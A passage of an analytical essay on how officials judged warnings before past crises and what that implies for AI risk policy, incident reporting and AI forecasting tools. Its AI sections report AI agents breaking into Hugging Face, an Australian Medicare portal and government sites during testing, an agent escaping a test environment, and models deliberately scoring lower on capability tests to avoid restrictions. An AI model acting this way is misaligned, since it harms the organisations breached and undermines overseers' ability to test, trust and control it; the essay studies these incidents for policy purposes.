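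Denrell and Fang's results are a reason to check a forecaster's whole record before giving special weight to one famous success, but they don't mean that regulators should listen only to conventional forecasters. If crashes come in 4% of years, someone who never predicts one is right 96% of the time but useless as a source of warnings. Average accuracy also treats a missed crash and a false alarm as equally bad, though a missed crash may do society much more harm.

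### Hindsight and noise

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias by giving people a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then asking how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who were not told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average and a Gurkha victory 21%. Those told that the British had won gave a British victory 57%, and those told, falsely, that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38%. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and they still rated the outcome they had been told about as more likely.

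Anyone who reads Rajan's speech today knows that a crisis followed, so the parts about default guarantees and short-term pay stand out, and the words "albeit still small" are easy to overlook. Readers in 2005 also saw warnings about dangers that did not materialise. Many economists expected foreigners to stop buying American debt, causing the dollar to collapse. Nouriel Roubini, one of Bezemer's twelve, wrote in 2005 with Brad Setser that this could happen before the end of 2006. When the crisis came, investors rushed to buy American government debt and the dollar rose.

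Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) concludes that American analysts had plenty of relevant signals before the Japanese attack of December 1941 but could not pick them out from the "noise" of irrelevant ones. The Americans could read Japan's diplomatic messages, including one from that September asking the Japanese consulate in Honolulu to report which part of Pearl Harbor each warship was in. That request looks like a clear warning now, but Tokyo was also asking about ships in Manila, Panama and other ports, and many signs pointed to an attack on Southeast Asia or the Soviet Union. Japan did attack Southeast Asia at almost the same time as Pearl Harbor.

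Her account does not excuse every failure, since more analysts or better communication between the army and the navy might have helped separate some of the signals from the noise.

### Warnings about a pandemic

Warnings of a pandemic were common before 2020. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which WHO and the World Bank had set up, warned of a real threat of a fast-moving respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. Some similar warnings had not come true. In 2005 David Nabarro, who coordinated the United Nations' response to bird flu, said that the next flu pandemic could kill between 5 million and 150 million people. WHO distanced itself from the upper figure the next day, and bird flu never spread widely among people.

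Some official warnings were about the wrong danger. In its 2017 register of national risks, the UK government put pandemic flu near the top but suggested that a newly emerging infectious disease might kill up to 100 people, so a minister who read the register carefully would have prepared for flu.

A few warnings became much more specific after the outbreak in Wuhan. On 31 January 2020, Joseph Wu, Kathy Leung and Gabriel Leung of the University of Hong Kong warned in *The Lancet* that self-sustaining outbreaks in major cities around the world could become inevitable without large-scale public health measures. They based this on travel data and estimates of the epidemic's size. Their warning was clear, and it appeared seven weeks before the UK's lockdown.

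Good forecasters still disagreed with the warning, at least about how fast the virus would spread. On 20 February about 76,000 people were known to have caught it, nearly all in China, where new cases were falling. Good Judgment, a company that recruits people with strong forecasting records, had asked its "superforecasters" how many cases WHO would report by 20 March. They put the chance of more than 200,000 at 3%, and WHO reported about 234,000. American share prices had reached a record the day before the forecast, so investors weren't expecting a disaster either.

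Events with a 3% chance do happen, so one surprise doesn't prove that 3% was a bad estimate. The estimate does make it harder to argue that any sensible person could have seen in mid-February what would happen in March. In *A Failure, but Not of Prediction* (2020), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that people had waited for near-certainty, when even a 10% chance of a pandemic was a good reason to prepare.

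### What a warning is worth

Suppose that crises come in 4% of years. Warnings come before 60% of crises, but also in 20% of quiet years. Over 1,000 years, we would expect the following:

| | Years with a warning | Years without a warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| No crisis | 192 | 768 | 960 |
| Total | 216 | 784 | 1,000 |

A crisis follows 24 of the 216 warnings, or about 11%. A warning almost triples the probability of a crisis, but eight out of nine warnings are still false alarms. A historian who studies only the 40 crises will find that a warning came before most of them. She can correctly write that officials ignored 24 warnings, but she won't see the other 192, which they were right to doubt.

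Several independent warnings are stronger evidence than one. In this example, each warning is three times as common before a crisis as in a quiet year, so it triples the odds of a crisis. The odds start at 1 to 24 and rise to 1 to 8 after one warning, 3 to 8 (27%) after two, and 9 to 8 (53%) after three. But warnings are rarely independent. Borio and White, Buffett, and Rajan all cited the market panic of 1998, so their warnings were weaker evidence than three based on separate observations.

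By the rule from the first section, an 11% chance of losing 100 justifies spending up to 11 on preventing the loss. A precaution that costs 8 is therefore worth taking after a warning, but not in an ordinary year, when the chance of a crisis is 4%. Taking it after all 216 warnings would cost 1,728 and prevent losses of 2,400. A government that did this would look foolish eight times out of nine, but its policy would still be right. If the precaution worked only half the time, though, it would prevent losses of 1,200, which is less than it cost, and the policy would be a mistake.

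The answer therefore depends on which precaution someone proposes. Raising interest rates to prevent a financial crisis destroys jobs throughout the economy. *Did Central Banks Cause the Last Financial Crisis?* (Turner, 2017) concludes from recent history that raising them more than the economic outlook justifies would not be the right policy for financial stability. Finding out which firms had promised to cover losses on mortgage securities would have cost very little. Taiwan's checks on passengers from Wuhan were a small enough burden to make sense at a probability of 1%, whereas closing a city would need much more than 11%.

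Some precautions don't depend on a warning. The world had four flu pandemics between 1918 and 2019, which is about a 4% chance each year. At that rate, a stock of masks that lasts ten years has about a one in three chance of being needed. The pre-2020 warnings could therefore justify buying a stock without giving a date.

### Disasters that did not happen

Official reviews mostly study disasters that happened. Suppose that governments act on half of all warnings and that action always works. In the example above, 12 of the 24 crises with warnings would never occur. Governments would have ignored the warnings before all of the other 12, so a historian who studied only those might conclude that governments never listen. People are easily misled by selected examples like these. In an experiment in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, participants saw successful companies that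 were either all founded by university dropouts or all founded by graduates. Those shown the dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on another company founded by a dropout, even though participants recognised that the examples were biased.

Including cases where governments did act gives a fairer picture, but these are hard to judge too. In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a swine flu virus that experts thought resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme because it seemed to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare paralysing illness, in roughly one in 100,000 people. The virus had not spread beyond the base. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the next administration,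 criticised officials for deciding in March both to make the vaccine and to give it to everyone, when they could have made it and then waited to see whether the virus spread. An 11% chance of a pandemic might justify making a vaccine without justifying giving it to everyone.

In 2009 a new H1N1 flu virus caused a milder pandemic than officials had feared. Researchers later estimated that it killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine but vaccinated only about 6 million people, and critics accused the government of wasting money. The French state's stock of masks then fell from more than a billion to little over 100 million surgical masks by early 2020. The embarrassment over the vaccines probably made it harder to defend spending on masks, although budget pressure and a decision to make employers hold their own stocks also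 contributed.

The year-2000 problem is harder to classify. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and little went wrong on 1 January. The repairs may have prevented a disaster, or the danger may have been small. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the money was wasted, since countries that had done far less, such as Italy, also had few problems. But those countries relied less on old custom-made software and benefited from repairs that American manufacturers had already made to their products. The fault was certainly real, since it caused a hospital computer in Sheffield to miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

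Whether a warning counts as false can also depend on when somebody checks. After 2008 central banks cut interest rates nearly to zero and bought huge amounts of bonds, and critics predicted financial ruin. *New Monetary Policy Revolution* (2021) judged that these "Jeremiahs" were wrong. US inflation then reached 9% in 2022, and Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. This was not the predicted ruin, and the pandemic and the war in Ukraine caused much of the inflation, but the critics' record looks somewhat better now than it did in 2021.

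### Which criticisms hold up

Some people saw trouble coming before the 2008 crisis, but officials did not ignore a clear prediction of it. Borio and White, Buffett and Rajan identified real weaknesses without saying when they would matter, and the people who did give dates were often off by years or wrong about something else. On this evidence, regulators can't fairly be blamed for failing to foresee September 2008, but they can be blamed for not taking modest steps that didn't depend on a forecast, such as restricting abusive loans or finding out who would owe collateral to whom if a large insurer lost its credit rating.

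The same distinction applies to early 2020. In mid-February, ministers who did not expect a lockdown agreed with some of the world's best forecasters. But expanding testing, ordering protective equipment and planning for a lockdown would all have been reasonable if the chance of one was 10%, and arguably if it was 3%.

Criticism is strongest when it relies on what officials believed before they knew the outcome. Ma Xiaowei gave his private warning six days before the Chinese public heard of the danger, and in September 2020 the British government chose a measure that its scientific advisers had already called unlikely to work. Hindsight cannot have affected either judgement, and citing them does not require searching old warnings for the ones that came true.

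## How does the evidence on AI risk differ from the evidence in past crises?

Hindsight cannot distort how people judge the warnings about AI, because nobody knows the outcome yet. Officials have to judge them with the same uncertainty that ministers faced when they read the reports from Wuhan in early 2020. Researchers who study AI risk noticed this resemblance while the pandemic was still spreading.

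### A debate from 2020

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, compared the coronavirus pandemic with a gradual transition to advanced AI in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). She used Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. A slow takeoff seems safer than a sudden one because people would have time to learn from weaker systems, notice warning signs and agree that there is a problem.

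Krakovna argued that the world had all of these advantages with COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. Governments had dealt with SARS but did not adapt its lessons to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month's warning, and most did not use it to stock protective equipment or expand testing. In March 2020 many people still dismissed the virus as no worse than flu. She expected agreement about AI to come even later, because the danger is less tangible and people can dismiss each advance as not real AI.

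Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI safety, gave three reasons to expect a better response to AI risk than to COVID-19. First, the pandemic brought new problems, whereas he thought researchers could find the causes of misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend) in weaker systems first. Second, most institutions took about two months to act on the virus, which was too slow, but he expected them to have several years to make decisions about AI. Third, people can choose not to build a dangerous AI system, but they can only limit the damage from a new virus. He largely gave up the first argument when another commenter pointed out that governments had also failed at familiar problems. Krakovna disputed the third, since safer laboratories and less contact with wild animals can prevent some pandemics.

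The computer engineer Wei Dai was more pessimistic. He expected AI risk to become politicised and thought a dangerous AI system would easily find human allies to help it block a response.

Six years later, the evidence on whether institutions learn from warning signs is mixed. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, when some of them broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called this a "warning shot" and said it was strengthening its security, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. On 20 September another agent escaped from a test environment, but OpenAI noticed within minutes. The company seems to have improved faster at detecting escapes than at preventing them. Krakovna had become slightly more hopeful after governments reacted faster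 to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. She thought small AI disasters might teach institutions to respond, at least to warning signs like those they had already seen.

Shah was right that there would be years to prepare. His point about prevention also holds, since companies still choose what to train. OpenAI, for example, paused some training in 2026. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face did it during a test, so not releasing a dangerous system would not have prevented the harm.

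Dai's prediction has partly come true. California's attorney general, a Democrat, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, while the White House relied on an agreement with AI companies that KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes as nonbinding. But Gavin Newsom, a Democratic governor, vetoed California's main AI safety bill in 2024, so the parties are not neatly divided over regulation. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a later forum post about the whole pandemic, predicts widespread misinformation once AI affects everyday politics.

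### What decision-makers can observe

The evidence on AI is weaker than the evidence in past crises in some respects but not in all.

| | COVID-19 | 2008 crisis | Climate change | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Flu pandemics, SARS | Many banking crises | None in human history, but well-tested physics | None |
| Growth that people can measure | Cases, given enough tests | Debt and house prices | Carbon dioxide and temperature | Skill at tasks |
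| Expert agreement | Divided until March 2020 | Divided until the crash | Strong since the 1990s | Divided |
| Who held the data | Chinese officials, then every country with tests | Banks, and regulators who could inspect them | Mostly public researchers | Mostly the developers |
| Speed | Doubled in days | Built up over years, broke within weeks | Decades | Skills double in months |
| Harm visible before it is irreversible? | Yes, with a lag of weeks | Yes, in mortgage defaults | Partly | So far, in small incidents |

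A health minister can estimate the yearly risk of a flu pandemic from past ones, without knowing anything about the next virus. No AI system has permanently escaped human control, so nobody can calculate the yearly risk of that in the same way. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of such a risk because "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions".

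An absence of disasters is also weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it in 1986. A vehicle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on every flight would survive nine flights 39% of the time. The good record of AI systems is even weaker evidence about the next one, because each generation is more capable than the last.

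AI does have a growth curve. The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence from before December 2025, that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would double more than three times in the two years a parliament might take to pass a law, about as many doublings as British infections went through in 12 days in March 2020. Shah's "years" may therefore be less time than they sound. However, infection counts measure harm directly, while task length measures a skill that people can use for good or ill, so a doubling of the skill need not double the danger.

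Tests of AI models can also go wrong because the model responds to being tested, which a virus does not do. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become more likely to recognise when someone is testing them. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. The closest parallel in past crises is China's Great Leap Forward, when the harvest figures came from officials whose careers depended on them.

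The hardest question is whether people will see a danger from AI before it becomes irreversible. In a report published in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues defined loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They judged that existing systems could not cause this. Models had shown some of the relevant behaviour in laboratories, but they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Within months, AI agents were entering real organisations' systems. None of these incidents met the report's definition of loss of control, and the damage seems to have been limited.

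Such incidents are useful warnings, but they might not continue, because a more capable system that pursued the wrong goals might be better at hiding those goals. A growing danger from AI could therefore become harder to notice, unlike a growing epidemic, which becomes more obvious as hospitals fill up.

### Forecasts decades apart

Climate scientists broadly agreed on the main facts by the mid-1990s, but AI researchers have not reached similar agreement. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think human extinction is plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them.

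The difference is clearest in forecasts of timing. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, and it published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

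The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, expects a different milestone much sooner. This milestone, which it calls "Automated Coder", is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the median forecast of one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's August forecasts were slightly earlier.

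The gap between 2028 and 2050 overstates the disagreement, because writing software is only one of the many occupations AGI would have to master. The AI Futures Project also assumes that progress is as fast as technically feasible and that governments don't slow it down. Its members also disagree with each other. Brendan Halstead thought the group's model was too confident, so he lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

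The simplest version of their method shows why such forecasts are uncertain. It takes the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder keeps doubling. Kokotajlo estimates that AI doubles programmers' speed today, that the remainder doubles every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would mark the arrival of the Automated Coder. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so counting from August 2026 gives a forecast of May 2028.

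But the starting figure is disputed. Kokotajlo treats a speed-up of 1.04 as a lower bound, based on a METR study that probably underestimated the effect, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With the same doubling time, starting at 4 would move the date up to September 2027, and starting at 1.04 would delay it until spring 2030. The doubling time is also a guess. Epidemiologists were similarly uncertain about the number of infections in early 2020, but they could reduce that uncertainty within weeks by testing more people.

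Neither group has been reliably right so far. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took a person about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, at 3.1 hours. The AI Futures Project instead overestimated the pace of progress in its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. It estimates that progress has been about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, which also overestimated how much the public would be thinking about AI by now.

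The panel's underestimate of one benchmark suggests that its near-term forecasts were too cautious. It doesn't show that 2050 is too late a forecast for AGI, since a system can be good at software tasks and still fail at much of a lawyer's or manager's job.

Governments can make some decisions without settling this disagreement. Multiplying the panel's 25% by its 80% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Suppose AGI would have a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100 if it arrived. Someone who accepts the panel's figure would expect a loss of 2 by 2039, while someone who put the chance of AGI by then at 80% would expect a loss of 8. They would disagree about whether to spend 4 to prevent this loss, but both would agree to spend 1.

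In the same survey, 57.5% of experts but only 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years. With climate change, campaigners tried to make voters as worried as scientists were. With AI, voters may support precautions before experts agree they are needed, although the public also expects AI to have a smaller effect than experts expect.

### Who holds the evidence

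Clair Patterson could measure lead without the oil industry's permission, and university scientists could study CFCs themselves. Outsiders cannot study the most advanced AI so easily. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent researchers can't repeat the work. Companies also have internal systems that are more capable than those they sell. They publish only some of what they know about problems in training and results from internal tests.

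Companies have reasons to keep some of this private, such as protecting trade secrets, and reasons not to write it down at all. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible defect could help someone sue them. After Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

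The incidents of 2026 show in more detail how long outsiders had to wait. In the best-documented case, an OpenAI agent entered a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from papers the Australian government released on 23 November. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the breach to 18 June, which was already 19 June in Australia.

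| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
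| By 24 September | The public knows | 97 |

OpenAI seems not to have known about the breach for most of the 54 days before it recorded it, since it found the breach only by reviewing billions of past runs. But weak monitoring may have contributed to that ignorance. KPBS reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers thought important. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because the company had the facts and the Australian government did not, though OpenAI may have needed some of that time to check what had happened. The government caused the last delay, as the email sat unread for almost 36 hours and took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

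The delay may have mattered beyond Australia. The agents began attacking Hugging Face on 9 July, 20 days after the Medicare breach. If OpenAI had noticed the breach at once, it could have used that time to tighten its security.

Hugging Face, the victim, publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI worked out its agents' likely role on 20 July, according to its technical report, and published its full account on 26 August. As in Wuhan and at Chernobyl, important information came from outside the organisation that caused the problem.

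Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations, as *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on 31 July. The Anadolu Agency traced those cases to tests in April, so outsiders learned of the earliest about three months after it happened. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case on 10 September. On 10 October, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) reported that Anthropic's agents had also meddled with government sites during testing. KPBS reports that Meta has also found unauthorised break-ins by its own AI systems.

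The public still knows about only some of the incidents. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but had told state investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK. No court has tested these allegations, and not all the cases were successful attacks. The state also claims that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations and that most of these cases had not been public, according to Inc. Russia (2026). OpenAI told the American broadcaster NPR, in a report carried by KPBS, that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI company has identified.

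The companies disclosed some incidents voluntarily, unlike the officials in Wuhan who punished doctors for spreading the news. OpenAI has also started letting four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, examine internal models and training data. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property. This access gives outsiders better evidence than they had before, but OpenAI still decides what they can see.

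### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks takes time to collect. A government that acts early may adopt rules that don't work or do harm, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The previous edition of their report, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that a sudden leap in AI's abilities could make it impossible to reduce the harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written to advise the state after Newsom's veto, took up the same idea.

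The 2025 edition suggested two partial solutions: agreeing in advance on precautions to take if new evidence of danger appears, and requiring developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. The second resembles the American drug law that kept thalidomide off the market while Frances Kelsey asked for better data. But a rule that applies only at release would not have covered the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches, which happened during internal work.

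Casper and colleagues argue that demands for evidence can delay action and make the evidence harder to get. They compare a 2024 letter from Representative Zoe Lofgren and others opposing California's bill with a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco and a 1990 paper against action on climate change. In all three, the objection is that the evidence does not yet justify the proposed measures. Casper and colleagues also criticise an article by 17 researchers calling for "evidence-based" AI policy, which did not disclose that five of them had ties to companies.

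The comparison with tobacco shows that industries can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that everyone who asks for more evidence is stalling. Comparisons like this also rely on cases in which the danger turned out to be real. In 1976, American officials would have been right to insist on more evidence before trying to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu, because the feared epidemic never came.

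Casper and colleagues make a more useful distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies can sell. Process regulation limits how they do it, for example by requiring them to keep records, as food companies must print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering advanced models, protecting whistleblowers and reporting serious incidents.

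Extending the simple model from the first section shows how this can work. Suppose 1,000 governments each face a 2% chance of losing 100, and a strict rule costing 4 would prevent the loss. The rule isn't worth adopting, because the expected loss is only 2. Now suppose compulsory incident reports cost 0.2 and trigger a warning in half of the cases where the danger is real and in 10% of those where it isn't.

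Of the 20 governments in real danger, 10 get an alarm, and so do 98 of the other 980. About 9% of alarms are real, which is enough to justify adopting the strict rule after an alarm. Adopting it 108 times costs 432, and the reports cost another 200, so the governments spend 632 to prevent losses of 1,000. If half of the real alarms arrive too late to help, the policy prevents losses of only 500, which is less than it costs.

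Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the rules would burden companies, and they reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work. The second is that process rules would lead to stricter ones, which they say would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers. Their proposals have drawbacks that they treat lightly. For instance, rules that apply only to systems trained with more than a certain amount of computing power can miss dangerous ones, because developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it answers questions. Casper and colleagues accept that such thresholds are imperfect, but think the worst result of process rules would be some unnecessary paperwork.

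In a February 2025 count of seven jurisdictions, only the European Union had a requirement to report incidents in force, and Brazil had proposed one. A year later, Bengio and colleagues found that several jurisdictions, including China and the United States, had called for such measures or begun to introduce them.

Someone also has to read reports and pass them on. Australia already had an AI Safety Institute in September 2026, but the institute also did not learn of the Medicare breach until nine days after OpenAI's email.

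## What do past crises imply for speeding up the response to AI risk through better reasoning?

Incident reports would give governments more evidence about AI. Some researchers hope that AI could also help people reason better about the evidence they already have and respond to danger sooner.

### What the tools would do

Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* describes five designs. "Community notes for everything" would add context to misleading content anywhere on the internet, if a large proportion of readers found that context helpful. "Reliability tracking" would show how well a person's or organisation's past statements on a subject had held up. "Provenance tracing" would show where a claim came from and how robust it is. A fourth design would flag persuasive but misleading sentences, and a fifth would test AI systems for bias, flattery and manipulation. Forethought published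 the designs to encourage others to build them, so their effect on real decisions is still unknown.

It may be easier to get people to trust AI forecasting. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* points out that anyone can compare a forecast with what happened, but it is hard to judge whether an explanation improves our understanding or is only satisfying. It also warns that people might come to rely on an early tool that doesn't deserve their trust, and then find it hard to replace.

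Researchers could test AI forecasters on past crises. For example, they could train a model only on text from before July 2005, so that it had no hindsight, and ask it how likely American house prices were to fall. Lukas Finnveden suggests such experiments in an essay for Forethought but warns that documents are hard to date, because someone may have updated an old article after the event.

### Which failures they would repair

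The table matches six failures from the past crises with possible repairs.

| Failure | Example | What would have repaired it | Does a proposed tool do this? | Would action have come sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | The UK did not know how many people had the virus in early March 2020 | More testing | No | Probably, by days or weeks |
| Unconnected data | The FOMC heard in 2005 that house prices might be too high, and that high prices protected lenders | Someone to combine the two | AI analysts might | Possibly |
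| Overconfidence | Lehman's analysts gave falling house prices a 5% chance | Better-calibrated forecasts | AI forecasting and reliability tracking might | Possibly, for cheap precautions |
| Suppressed reports | Wuhan's cases did not reach Beijing | Reporting channels that local officials cannot block | No | Probably, in early January 2020 |
| Misread public opinion | People underestimate support for climate action | Accurate, well-known polls | AI advisers might | Slightly |
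| Manufactured doubt | Exxon's leaders dismissed climate models | Publicity for the company's own forecasts | Reliability tracking, provenance tracing and context notes might | Perhaps, in the US around 2010 |

The tools mostly help people judge claims that are already public, so they do little about missing or suppressed data. In January 2020, provenance tracing would have correctly traced the reports of no new cases to Wuhan's health commission, but the reports would still have been wrong. Reliability tracking might have helped more, because China had concealed SARS in 2003, although Taiwan's officials remembered that without any software.

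The tools are better suited to countering manufactured doubt. Exxon's scientists had published some of their projections, so software could have shown them beside the chief executive's claim that climate models were unproven. But context notes that appear only when a broad range of readers find them helpful may be rarest on the most divisive subjects.

Track records take a long time to expose overconfidence about rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 unrelated crises a 5% chance and three of them happen. A calibrated forecaster would see three or more about 8% of the time, so this record suggests overconfidence but doesn't prove it. An AI forecaster could answer thousands of short-range questions, but skill at those may not carry over to predicting a once-in-a-generation crash.

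### Do officials use the forecasts they get?

Officials acted on forecasts in some cases but not in others. The Imperial College report helped change British policy within days in March 2020, and projections of deaths, along with polls, preceded Trump's decision to extend the American distancing guidelines. In September 2020, Boris Johnson chose weaker measures despite SAGE's warning. In December 2007, several FOMC members were not alarmed when William Dudley explained how mortgage losses could spread.

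Experiments suggest that officials use information more readily when the remedy is cheap. Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) told Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, which made their municipalities about 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. But reminder letters cost little and bring in money, while slowing AI development would be expensive and unpopular with the companies doing it. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found that people who work on development policy changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news. Both experiments used research findings, not forecasts, but they give little reason to expect that a better forecast of an AI disaster would be enough to speed up the response.

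### Finnveden's estimate and the cases

Finnveden estimates that well-calibrated beliefs would more than halve the risk of an AI takeover. If so, more than half of that risk must come from situations in which better beliefs would change what people do.

In some past crises, decision-makers acted soon after new evidence arrived. The Federal Reserve supplied cash to banks within days of seeing credit markets seize up in August 2007, and DuPont agreed to give up CFCs nine days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported. Others were well informed but waited. China's leaders kept Ma Xiaowei's warning from the public for six days, and regulators recorded hundreds of serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual over several years before taking formal action.

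In past crises, many of those who waited could expect other people to bear much of the loss. An AI takeover would harm almost everyone, which supports Finnveden's view that powerful people need only understand the risk to act on it. But the gains from building powerful AI first would go mainly to the winner, and a company that slows down alone may fall behind. The actors who moved quickly in past crises had less reason to fear that a rival would profit from their caution. DuPont, which faced the most direct competition, gave up CFCs only after a treaty had limited its rivals too.

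The cases therefore support Finnveden's claim that better beliefs would reduce the risk, but they give little support for his figure. He is more likely to be right about a government that underestimates the danger than about companies in a close race.

### Could common knowledge make a joint slowdown possible?

Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* proposes a way out of the race. Governments, companies and the public would all consult AI advisers that reason reliably and share methods for establishing what is true. If letting AI systems rapidly build more capable successors really is dangerous, everyone would get the same warning and know that everyone else had too. Citizens might then discover that most people want to stop the race, and governments might find agreements that are safer for all of them.

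A simple example shows what this could achieve. Two companies each choose whether to race or slow down. If both slow down, each gains 10 and there is no danger. A company that races gains 12 if its rival slows down and 8 if its rival also races. A company that slows down alone gains 3. If either company races, there is also a chance of a disaster in which each loses 20. The table shows a company's expected gain if that chance is 5% or 20%.

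| The company | Its rival | Expected gain, 5% danger | Expected gain, 20% danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | Slows down | 10 | 10 |
| Races | Slows down | 11 | 8 |
| Races | Races | 7 | 4 |
| Slows down | Races | 2 | −1 |

If the danger is 5%, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so common knowledge does not help. At 20%, a company does best by doing whatever its rival does, and it should slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than 71% likely to do the same. Two companies that both believe the danger is 20% may still race because they doubt each other, and common knowledge could change that. The incentives change when the danger passes 10%, or 33% if each company counts only 30% of the disaster's harm.

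The climate surveys give some support to Goldhaber's idea, since people underestimate how many others want action. But Washington State's votes on carbon prices show that people can learn what others say they want and still be wrong about what those others will do. The company in the example needs to know what its rival will do.

Goldhaber lists several other problems. The advisers might flatter their users, their developers have a reason to play down catastrophic risks, and AI may become dangerous before anyone can build advisers that deserve trust. Similar advisers could also give a million people the same wrong answer, and their agreement would be hardly better evidence than one answer.

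### What companies and governments did in 2026

In 2026, evidence that AI agents could break into real organisations became public within weeks or months, so we can see who acted on it.

| Date | Who acted | What they did | Cost to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 1,171 employees of AI companies | Asked the US government to support work on ways to slow AI development jointly | Little |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announced a pause in some training | Some training time |
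| 12 September | Leaders of four AI companies | Endorsed a slower pace | None that day |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| 29 September | The White House and six companies | Announced a voluntary accord | No enforceable duties |
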